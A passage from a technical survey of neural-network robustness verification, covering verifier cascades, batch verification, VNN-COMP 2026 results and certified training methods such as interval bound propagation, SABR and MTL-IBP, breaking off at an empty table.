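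Branch and bound is also a good incomplete verifier when stopped early. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN, stopped early, certified more images than SDP-FO, an approximate solver for the semidefinite relaxation, in about a thousandth of the time. β-CROWN also tunes the ranges of hidden neurons, but it has to split neurons to beat the full linear program of Salman and colleagues, which already has the tightest ranges that the triangle relaxation allows.

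### How training changes the gap

How a network is trained can matter more than how it is verified. At ε = 0.1, the two-layer networks with adversarial and certified training had similar accuracies under attack, 84.1% and 86.6%, but the linear program certified 38.4% of the images on the first and 82.8% on the second. Certified training penalises weights for which the bound is loose, so a bound of the same kind is tight on the finished network. The network with certified training had only a slightly higher ordinary error here, 4.1% instead of 3.3%.

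Maleki and Adibi found the same effect with a fixed verifier. Both of their networks were trained to be provably robust, one with a linear-programming bound and the other with a semidefinite method that limits the network's gradient. A verifier based on linear programming certified 82% of the images on the first network and 42% on the second. By this verifier alone, the second network looks about half as robust, but the semidefinite verifier certified 88% on both.

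How many images an exact verifier can decide also depends on how the network was trained. Tjeng's verifier decided every image within the time limit on the networks with certified training, but left up to 41% of the images undecided on the others. The solver starts from a tighter relaxation on networks with certified training, so it needs fewer splits.

This is why a percentage measured on one network is a poor guide to another, even one of the same size. The figure also depends heavily on ε. On one normally trained network, the full linear program certified 73.6% of the images at ε = 0.02, 34.3% at 0.03 and 2.1% at 0.05. Maleki and Adibi's two networks looked equal at ε = 0.1, but at 0.25 a combination of the same two verifiers certified 36% on one and 78% on the other. Le and Cao found that, with ordinary training, changing the random seed can also shift the result by tens of percentage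 points.

### Weak attacks make bounds look loose

Part of the gap between a bound and an attack is due to the attack. The exact answers for the networks with certified training show how large that part can be. At ε = 0.1, the full linear program and PGD were 3.9 points apart, and PGD accounted for 1.1 of those points. At ε = 0.3, they were 2.9 points apart and PGD accounted for 2.6, so comparing the bound only with the attack would have overestimated the bound's looseness ninefold.

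On the other networks, the mixed-integer verifier left too many images undecided for such a calculation. On the adversarially trained network with one hidden layer, it found adversarial examples for 2.9% of the images on which PGD had failed, and there may be more among the undecided images. The uncertainty was greatest for the normally trained network at ε = 0.05, where the true robust accuracy could be between 6.0% and 46.6%.

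The accuracies under attack reported by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues are probably somewhat too high as well, because their attack took only 20 gradient steps from each starting point. It used 100 random starts per image on most networks and 10 on the large convolutional network and the CIFAR-10 network. A stronger attack would not change the ranking of the four methods, since all four were sound and were tested on the same images. It would narrow the remaining gap between the accuracy OptC2V verified and the accuracy under attack, but nobody has measured by how much.

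### Trying a cheap verifier first

A proof from any sound verifier is enough, so a user can start with a cheap one and pass on only the images it fails to certify. If the cheap verifier takes time T1 per image and certifies a share p, and the expensive one takes T2, the average time is

T1 + (1 − p)·T2.

Such a cascade certifies every image that either verifier can certify. Maleki and Adibi tried it with their two verifiers:

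| Training of the network | Certified by the linear program | Certified by the cascade | Semidefinite verifier alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a semidefinite method | 42% | 88% | 329 min | 191 min |
| With a linear-programming bound | 82% | 88% | 329 min | 59 min |

These are average times per image. The cascade's times appear to be calculated rather than measured, because they are exactly 58% and 18% of 329 minutes, and the savings of 42% and 82% equal the shares of images that the linear program certified. They leave out the linear program's own short running time and assume that the images it fails to certify take the semidefinite verifier no longer than average.

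Maleki and Adibi also simplified the semidefinite relaxation. On the network with semidefinite training, dropping two of the relaxation's constraints cut the time from 329 to 152 minutes and left the certified share at 88%. Dropping a third constraint reduced the certified share to 42%. A cascade that also steps through these versions, and skips those that add little, took 111 minutes on this network and 35 on the other, savings of 66% and 89.5%.

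An attack would be a useful first stage in the cascade. On the network trained with linear programming, the linear program certified 82% of the images and PGD succeeded on 12%, which leaves 6% for the semidefinite verifier. Without the attack, the cascade spends most of its time on images that can't be certified because they have adversarial examples.

### Verifying similar images together

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* saves time without loosening the answer. Its verifier, BaVerLy, extends MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier that Salman and colleagues also used. It works as follows:

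1. BaVerLy groups images of the same class for which similar sets of neurons are on, at most four or eight at a time.
2. It bounds each image's perturbation set separately up to an intermediate layer, and from there on a single mixed-integer program covers the whole group.
3. If the solver finds no counterexample, all the images in the group are robust.
4. Otherwise BaVerLy identifies the suspect image, verifies it alone and continues with the rest of the group.

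Joining the images at the input layer doesn't work because they are too far apart. Even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in some pixel, many times a typical ε. In a test on 100 images with a ten-hour limit, this approach proved at most two robust. BaVerLy settled the same set in 1.4 hours.

In 20 tests on sets of 100 images from one class, BaVerLy, which verifies images in groups, was 1.4 to 4.1 times as fast as MIPVerify, and 2.3 times as fast on average. In the best case, it cut the total time from 23.6 to 5.8 hours. It saved the most time when nearly every image was robust. When fewer than 90% were robust, it was never more than 1.7 times as fast, because each image that fails needs a separate run. The tests do not show whether grouping would help a faster verifier such as α,β-CROWN as much.

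The exact answers also show directly how tight an older method's bounds are. On a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1, 69 of 88 correctly classified images were robust. DeepZ, a fast linear method, proved 56 of them robust, or about four-fifths.

### From one network to another

When sound verifiers run on the same network, images and ε, the one that certifies more images is the better choice for that network, at least under the same time limit, but the order can change on a different network. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) gave the complete verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNenum 2,000 seconds per image on two networks that its authors consider hard. The third method in the table is the paper's own, which encodes only selected neurons exactly in a mixed-integer program.

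| Network | α,β-CROWN | NNenum | Partial mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 50% undecided, 1,026 s | 44% undecided, 1,046 s | 13% undecided, 46 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 20% undecided, 373 s | 40% undecided, 1,020 s | 11% undecided, 417 s |

NNenum did slightly better than α,β-CROWN on the first network and much worse on the second. The new method left the fewest images undecided on both. It was 22 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the MNIST network but slightly slower on the other.

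Results for larger networks are even harder to predict because exact answers are scarcer. Salman and colleagues computed them for networks with 200 or 500 hidden neurons. BaVerLy's CIFAR-10 network had 7,144, and MIPVerify took about four hours to determine whether perturbations could cause it to misclassify each of 50 images, but only at ε = 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level. The usual CIFAR-10 test allows changes about thirty times as large, which make many more neurons unstable.

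## What the verification competitions show

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own networks, computers and time limits. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, removes some of these differences. Its organisers run all the tools on the same questions, using rented computers of equal cost.

### Rules and scoring

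Developers of verifiers and other researchers propose the benchmarks, which are sets of related questions. Each question consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The networks use the standard ONNX file format, and the properties are written in VNN-LIB, a language for describing the allowed inputs and the outputs that would count as a violation. The rules limit the total time for a benchmark to six hours, enough for a hundred questions of 3.6 minutes each, but two benchmarks in 2026 had longer totals.

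Each team picks one of three machine types from Amazon's cloud service. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics card, and the other two each have fewer cores and a graphics card. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on the machine with a 24 GB card.

Ladner and colleagues, who organised the 2026 competition, report that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and a tool with a negative total gets 0. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so a benchmark with 12 questions counts as much as one with 1,080. Since 2025, tools have earned no extra points for speed, but they must still answer within the time limit.

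Usually nobody knows the right answers in advance. If two tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample that the organisers can check. A false proof therefore goes unpenalised unless another tool finds a counterexample.

### The 2026 results

Eleven teams entered thirteen tools, and the organisers presented the results in July 2026. The regular track consisted of benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for. It had 3,373 questions across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that came ninth.

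| Tool | Score | Questions solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the questions, and all of them on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The raw counts depend heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, which supplied 1,080 of the questions and more than half of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples. Its networks have only about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights).

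Most of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN missed were on the vision-transformer benchmark, where the tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 questions. No other tool proved more than 123. ACT took less than 1.5 seconds per question, including those that the others could not settle in 100 seconds, and the competition report doesn't explain how. The benchmark's creators had removed the images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example, so a tool that answered "robust" every time would probably have got full marks. Leaving ACT out of this benchmark raises α,β-CROWN's total to about 2,382 and Vibecheck's to about 2,313, but doesn't change the order of the first four.

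The penalties affected the ranking. NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks, including safeNLP, where it had solved 89% of the questions. If it had left those 94 questions unanswered, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT.

Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The two years' scores are not comparable, because the regular track had only 16 benchmarks in 2025. PyRAT also switched from a machine without a graphics card to one with a card, so its gain on NeuralSAT may be partly due to hardware. Comparing results with 2024 is even harder, because tools earned points for speed before 2025.

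The longest comparison uses a fixed set of 186 questions about small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Verification originally took between seconds and days per question, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds for a proof. Faster computers account for part of this improvement, but nobody has measured how much.

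### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in its first year. They produced it in two months by "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what the software should do and a language model writes the code. They used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8.

Vibecheck mostly uses the methods of established verifiers. It combines bound propagation, set-based analysis, mixed-integer programming and slopes optimised as in α-CROWN with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards, which is the only part Wehbe and Bak describe as possibly new. The result is therefore better evidence that experts can now rebuild a leading verifier quickly than that an AI system has found tighter bounds. Bak, one of the competition's organisers, had long experience of the field and also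 worked on nnenum, a much older verifier that finished eleventh.

Vibecheck, whose code a language model wrote, received no penalties. This is encouraging, but the competition detects a false proof only if another tool refutes it.

### How large a network can be verified

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks from the regular track.

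| Benchmark | Size of the largest network | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
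| Reduced object detector | images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Stability of a controller | 275 parameters | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

VGG-16 is an image classifier with 150,528 input values. Some of its 18 questions allow only one pixel to change, and others allow every pixel to change. α,β-CROWN proved 15 in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three, presumably those with the largest perturbation sets, took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds, close to the average limit of 1,200 seconds. If only a few pixels can change, most neurons stay stable and need no relaxation, however many weights the network has. Another benchmark has networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of its 21 questions.

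The smallest network in the table was much harder for most tools to verify. The properties to be proved for it cover large regions of a controller's possible states instead of small changes to one input. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of these properties, and the other tools proved none.

The ResNets are closer to the networks used in ordinary practice. These image classifiers have 17 to 19 convolutional layers, which pass the same small filter over the whole image, and connections that skip some layers. The larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks is almost a standard ResNet-18. With 100 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 20% of the CIFAR-100 questions and about 12% of the TinyImageNet questions undecided.

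The transformer benchmark had to use networks of only two or three layers and replace layer normalisation, a standard operation, with one that is easier to verify. The two networks classify only 60% and 62% of undisturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even with these simplifications, and with pixel changes limited to 1/255, or one brightness level, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of the 200 questions.

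The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 in which a much smaller network replaces the part that processes the image. The property to be verified is also fairly weak. It requires only that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object, so a proof does not rule out additional false detections.

Other benchmarks use more realistic kinds of perturbation, but very small ones. One covers movements of an indoor robot's camera on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 questions.

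### Attempts on language models

In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons classifies the list. Only the classifier is verified. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the region to verify is the smallest box containing the lists for several rewordings of that sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

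*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempted to verify that GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, predicts the same next token (a word or part of a word) when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. The method uses the network's derivatives to estimate how the scores it gives to possible next tokens can change. Calculating the derivatives for all 50,257 tokens GPT-2 chooses among would take too much computation.

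The method also relies on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it declared some predictions stable that were not. With a multiplier of 2, no such cases appeared in 450 tests, 150 on GPT-2 and 300 on BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters, but the success rate at ε = 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. Each BERT-tiny input was checked with 2,000 random samples and a gradient attack. Because the multiplier is supported by experiments and not by a proof, the method's positive answers are not certificates.

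NeuralSAT's developers proposed ZonoGPT in 2026 as a step towards computing bounds for large GPT models. The competition has no benchmark for such models, so its results don't show how well these methods would do on them.

### Who chooses the questions

Competitors proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of those. This did not obviously help α,β-CROWN, since the only three benchmarks on which it lost points were ones its own team had proposed.

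A more important problem is that the questions are not a random sample. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify and kept only some of those with known adversarial examples. The transformer benchmark excludes both kinds of image. Another benchmark, built from networks with certified training, was designed to include questions that α,β-CROWN had failed to resolve in 1,000 seconds.

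Filtering makes a benchmark better at separating strong tools, but the percentage solved is no longer a certified accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images correctly, plain CROWN verifies 600 of them, and an attack succeeds on 200. The remaining 200 go into the benchmark. A tool that proves 120 of these scores 60%, although 72% of the 1,000 images have been proved robust. A tool that can verify only the 600 easy images scores zero.

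Filtering with CROWN may also distort comparisons between different kinds of verifier. The filter leaves only questions that are hard for CROWN, but these may be easier for a tool with different bounds, and some of the removed questions may be hard for that tool.

Competition also differs from ordinary use in that teams may choose separate settings for each benchmark. The developers of NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, say that they adapt their method to each one, while NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no such tuning. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the teams had to commit to their settings before the final questions became public, so they could not fit them to individual questions. The teams still know what type of network to expect, whereas an engineer with a new network has to find suitable settings without that help.

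Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include reducing tuning and adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. The set of benchmarks currently changes every year, so a higher share of solved questions can mean better verifiers or easier questions.

### One best verifier or several

In a 2024 study, Matthias König and colleagues at Leiden University compared verifiers on 79 networks from a user's point of view instead of a developer's. They found that no single verifier was best on all questions and that some did well where others did badly. They recommended considering a portfolio of several verifiers.

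The 2026 competition seems to contradict this. Apart from ACT's unexplained result, no tool solved more questions than α,β-CROWN on any regular benchmark except TinyImageNet, where Vibecheck found one more counterexample. But the competition used newer versions of the tools, tuned by their own developers, and speed within the time limit didn't count. Vibecheck was often faster on the TinyImageNet questions that took longest, including one it finished in 30 seconds while α,β-CROWN took 63. α,β-CROWN was faster on VGG-16, where it usually took 9 seconds and Vibecheck 35.

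Tests outside the competition also support the Leiden finding. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, other verifiers settled dozens of questions that α,β-CROWN had left open. α,β-CROWN is the obvious choice for someone who can run only one tool, but trying a second on the undecided questions is still worthwhile.

### Why a score does not measure tightness

Counterexamples, which need no bound, earn as many points as proofs. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN received the full 100 points without proving anything. In the extended track, which contains the less popular benchmarks, it answered all 245 questions, 154 of them with counterexamples.

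SuperSimple's results give some idea of how much the bounds contribute. The tool first runs a gradient attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither succeeds. Its author, Konstantin Kaulen, entered it to find out how many questions simple methods can answer. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most of the difference in proofs probably comes from branch and bound, which SuperSimple lacks. The comparison is not exact, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and the filtering had removed many questions that CROWN could prove.

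On some benchmarks, the simple bounds were enough. SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 provable questions about a malware classifier, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

The score also depends on how a network is written. The ReluSplitter benchmark contains existing networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which loosens the relaxations. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 questions, some of which use the original networks, while PyRAT solved 78% and SuperSimple 43%.

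A tool can get full marks on a benchmark without computing a sound bound. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimisation. If the estimated range contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer, Sarthak Das, says these answers are unsound. The competition nevertheless counted 204 of them as correct proofs, and on two benchmarks SobolBox received 100 points, the same as α,β-CROWN.

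## Training networks so that they can be proved robust

Complete verifiers settle many questions about small networks, but they fail almost entirely on larger ones that were not trained to be provably robust. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) adversarially trained ten image classifiers, two for each of five combinations of dataset and ε. All used the seven-layer CNN-7 design, which has about 230,000 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10. A complete verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images. It proved none of them robust on any of the ten networks, although accuracy under attack was 99% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 72% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. With only ten images tested, the provable share for any one network could still be as high as a quarter, but chance is a less plausible explanation for the lack of a single proof in all 100 attempts.

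### Why ordinary training leads to loose bounds

Interval propagation is the simplest example of the problem. It computes the half-width of a neuron's range by multiplying each input's half-width by the absolute value of its weight and adding the results. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If the inputs vary independently, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum varies about as much as a single input. But the half-width grows tenfold, because the method must allow for every input shifting the sum in the same direction. ReLU halves a range centred on zero, so the ranges grow about fivefold per layer and more than 3,000-fold over five layers.

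The ordinary loss does not penalise such weights. Linear relaxations capture some of the cancellation, but their bounds also become loose when the ranges are wide, because wide ranges make neurons unstable.

Adversarial training helps a little. When Mao and colleagues added random noise to MNIST images, fewer neurons switched on or off in adversarially trained networks than in ordinarily trained ones, and far fewer did in networks trained with intervals. At ε = 0.1, a network trained with intervals had about a third as many switching neurons as one trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial method.

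### Putting the bound into the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which for two classes is usually log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. This loss is small when the margin is large. Training for robustness would ideally minimise the largest loss over the perturbation set, but computing that maximum exactly takes too long. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, which can be lower than the true maximum. Certified training computes the loss from a proven lower bound on the margin, so the result is never below the true maximum but may be far above it.

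For the example network at ε = 1, the figures are:

| Margin used in the loss | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed input | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Interval bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

We can see how the interval loss changes a network by giving x2 an adjustable weight c. The two units become ReLU(x1 + c·x2) and ReLU(x1 − c·x2), with c = 1 in the original network. For any c between 0 and 1, the true worst-case margin is 0.5, so a loss based on a perfect attack does not depend on c. The interval bound is 0.5 − 2c, so interval training pushes c towards 0, where the bound is exact and the proof succeeds. But at c = 0 the network no longer uses x2, so accuracy falls if x2 helped to tell the classes apart.

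Sven Gowal and others made interval training work on image classifiers in 2018. Training at the full ε from the start was unstable, so they raised ε from zero over hundreds of passes through the training data. They also mixed in the ordinary loss with a weight κ that fell from 1 to 0 over the same period. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and others shortened this schedule by choosing starting weights that keep the ranges from growing too large and adding a penalty on wide ranges. They also used batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values during training.

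### Weakening the interval loss

Later methods keep the interval calculation but make it less pessimistic.

SABR, from 2023, uses interval propagation on only a small part of the perturbation set. An attack first finds a bad input, and interval propagation then bounds the loss over a small box around it. In the example, the attack might find x1 = 1, x2 = 0. A box a fifth as wide as the square, shifted just enough to stay inside it, covers x1 from 0.6 to 1 and x2 from −0.2 to 0.2. The interval bound on the margin over this box is 0.1, so the loss is 0.64 instead of 1.70.

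TAPS, also from 2023, divides the network instead of the input set. It propagates intervals through the early layers, then runs an attack on the remaining layers within the resulting box. The intervals overestimate the loss and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

Alessandro De Palma and others proposed the simplest mixture, MTL-IBP, in a paper published in 2024. Its loss is a weighted sum,

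L = α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·L_attack,

where L_IBP is the interval loss, L_attack is the loss at the input the attack found, and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the example's loss is 0.1 × 1.70 + 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.60. If the attack fails and stays at the undisturbed input, the loss is only 0.24, below the true worst case of 0.47.

SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP do not train on a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The final certificates are still sound, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

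The benefit of training less strictly for tight interval bounds depends on ε. Mao and colleagues estimated how close each network's interval bounds were to the exact ones. At small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, but at large ε there was no clear pattern. Training for nearly exact interval bounds severely restricts the weights, and at small ε a good verifier can certify networks without that restriction.

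### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that a tighter relaxation can be worse for training, even though it proves more on a fixed network. They measured the tightness of five relaxations on one ordinarily trained MNIST network, using the area under the curve of certified images against ε. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The table shows the results for convolutional networks, at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

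| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Loss has jumps | Loss is highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | no | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | yes | no |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | yes | yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | yes | yes |

hBox uses exact equations for stable neurons and intervals for unstable ones, so it is always at least as tight as plain intervals. With a perfect training procedure, it could not do worse, because it certifies every network that intervals certify. It did worse on both datasets, which means that gradient descent must have found worse weights. Across six combinations of dataset and network, intervals lost only once, by 0.7 points to CROWN-IBP.

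### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, with input x and weight w both between −1 and 1, has a true minimum over x of 1 for every w. CROWN sets the slope of its lower line according to whether the unit's range is mostly negative or mostly positive. For w up to 0, the slope is 0 and the bound is 1. For w above 0, the slope is 1 and the bound is w, so the bound drops from 1 to 0 as w passes 0. The gradient just before the drop is zero, so it does not indicate that a drop is coming. Interval and DeepZ bounds never jump this way.

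The other cause is sensitivity, or how irregularly the bound can respond to a change in the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by δ, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. In DeepZ and CROWN, the upper line has slope u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on the weights, and these ratios multiply from layer to layer. The bound is then a ratio of polynomials in δ. With k layers of M ReLUs, these polynomials can have degree up to 2·3^(k−1)·M^k, which is 60,000 for two layers of 100. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

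Both effects showed up in experiments. One experiment used gradient descent on the first layer of a randomly initialised network to raise a lower bound on one output. CROWN's bound could have gone higher than the interval bound, but gradient descent hit a jump in CROWN's bound and ended lower. With DeepZ, gradient descent stopped at a poor local maximum. During full training runs, hBox's loss jumped mainly at the start, when many neurons were changing between stable and unstable. DeepZ's loss became highly sensitive early on.

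In the most direct test, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately added jumps to interval training. They widened every range by a fixed amount before each ReLU, then compared this with versions whose extra width never exceeded that amount but jumped up and down as the range changed. With a maximum widening of 2, the fixed version certified 73.4% of MNIST images. A version with few jumps, which was tighter, certified 78.3%. With a hundred times as many jumps, the figure fell to 68.0%, and with a thousand times as many, to 11.3%, about what a network that always gives the same answer would get. At a maximum widening of 0.01, the jumps made no difference.

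Jumps can ruin training, but a few of them matter less than tightness. The two properties also do not explain how the tighter relaxations rank. CROWN-IBP did better than DeepZ in all six combinations, even though it has both faults and DeepZ has only one.

Attempts to repair the relaxations also failed. For example, fixing the slope of CROWN's lower line at 1 removes the jump described above but creates another elsewhere, and removing that one too makes the bound much looser. Both versions produced worse networks than CROWN, and none of the tested modifications beat interval bounds.

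### Smoothing the loss

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the relaxation unchanged but smooths the loss by averaging it over many copies of the weights, each slightly altered by Gaussian noise. In the example with the jump at w = 0, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the loss fall gradually, from 0.98 at w = −0.2 to 0.22 at w = 0.2. Gradient descent can then reverse direction before w reaches the drop.

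The PGPE version needs only loss values, so it also works with relaxations that have no usable gradient. The RGS version uses gradients and is much faster. With tight relaxations, they beat the best existing methods on the same network architecture in many settings. This is good evidence that the paradox comes from the optimisation and not from tightness itself.

Intervals are still the standard choice. In 2025, Mao and colleagues considered them the most effective relaxation for training, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places them at the core of all recent leading methods. Intervals also need so little computation that one can train a larger network with them, an advantage that a comparison on the same architecture leaves out.

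### What the trained networks achieve

Mao and colleagues corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, then retrained the main methods on CNN-7 with the same schedule and carefully tuned settings. The last two rows of the table show Ladner and colleagues' results for newer MTL-IBP networks trained with the open-source library CTRAIN. All figures are for CIFAR-10, where ordinary training of CNN-7 reaches 91.27% accuracy.

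| Training | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (EDAC) | 89.18% | 0 of 10 images | 72.42% | 78.95% | 0 of 10 images | 42.48% |
| Intervals | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 62.62% | 49.96% | 35.25% | 35.69% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
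| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |
| MTL-IBP, CTRAIN | 83.54% | 66.04% | – | 57.19% | 35.49% | – |
| MTL-IBP, CTRAIN, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | – | 57.74% | 34.60% | – |

At 8/255, the EDAC network's attacked accuracy is 7.1 points higher than the certified accuracy of Mao's MTL-IBP network. It would be wrong to blame loose bounds for the whole difference. On the MTL-IBP network itself, attacked and certified accuracy are only 0.6 points apart, so missed proofs account for at most that much. The other 6.5 points separate two different networks. Some of them may be adversarial examples that the attack missed on the EDAC network, and the rest is robustness that certified training gave up to make the proofs possible. At 2/255, the total difference is 8.0 points, of which missed proofs account for up to 3.3. (The figure of 42.48% applies to CNN-7 and is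 not a record for CIFAR-10, since much larger networks do better.)

The loss in ordinary accuracy is greater. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training lowers it from 91% to 79%, and MTL-IBP lowers it to 54%. Training for robustness therefore loses about 12 points, and making the robustness provable loses another 25, or 22 with the CTRAIN network. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP loses only 0.3 points in total. The heavy loss on CIFAR-10 may be partly because certified training switches off neurons to narrow the ranges. Adversarial training kept more neurons active when ε was large, but none of the certified methods did.

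Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely risen since 2021, when Shi and others reported 34.97% for interval training. The CTRAIN network reaches 35.49%, although ordinary accuracy rose from 48.94% to 57.19%. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 66.04% over the same period.

Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that progress at the larger ε has stalled. For each method, they ran three automated searches of 100 settings each for the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. Plain interval training then reached 35.35% certified accuracy at 8/255, less than 0.2 points below the best figure in the table. SABR and MTL-IBP still gave slightly better trade-offs where certified accuracy was highest, while interval training and CROWN-IBP gave slightly better ones where ordinary accuracy was higher. At 2/255, SABR gave the best ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP gave slightly higher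 certified accuracy.

Most of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose settings using the same test images they report results on. When Kaulen and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the training images to choose settings, every method did worse at 2/255. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer images.

The random seed matters much less here than in Le and Cao's experiments with ordinary training. The standard deviation across three seeds was at most 0.5 points, compared with 28.9 in their experiments. But 0.5 points is still larger than any difference in certified accuracy at 8/255 between the four certified methods of Mao and colleagues in the table.

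The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified methods on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and found 452 of 10,000 images that could not be certified on any of the six networks. If the failures had been independent, almost no images would have failed on all six. Higher certified accuracy was not associated with better results on 15 other kinds of image corruption, such as stripes and changes in brightness.

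Newer work tries to recover some of the lost accuracy by having the certified network learn from an adversarially trained one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* both take this approach.

### Verification becomes the bottleneck

The improvements at 2/255 depend on slow, exact verification. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and certified them using only CROWN. Interval training reached 53.21% certified accuracy and MTL-IBP reached 50.09%, although MTL-IBP leads by more than eight points in the table above, which uses a complete verifier. MTL-IBP optimizes the weights less strongly for tight bounds, so verification then requires more branch and bound.

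α,β-CROWN sometimes reaches its time limit without deciding whether a network is robust on an image. Ladner and colleagues report that on six CTRAIN networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided. At 1,000 seconds each, these cases took about 35 days of computing time. Adding the undecided images to the certified ones gives an upper limit on each network's true robust accuracy.

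| Dataset and ε | Network | Certified | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
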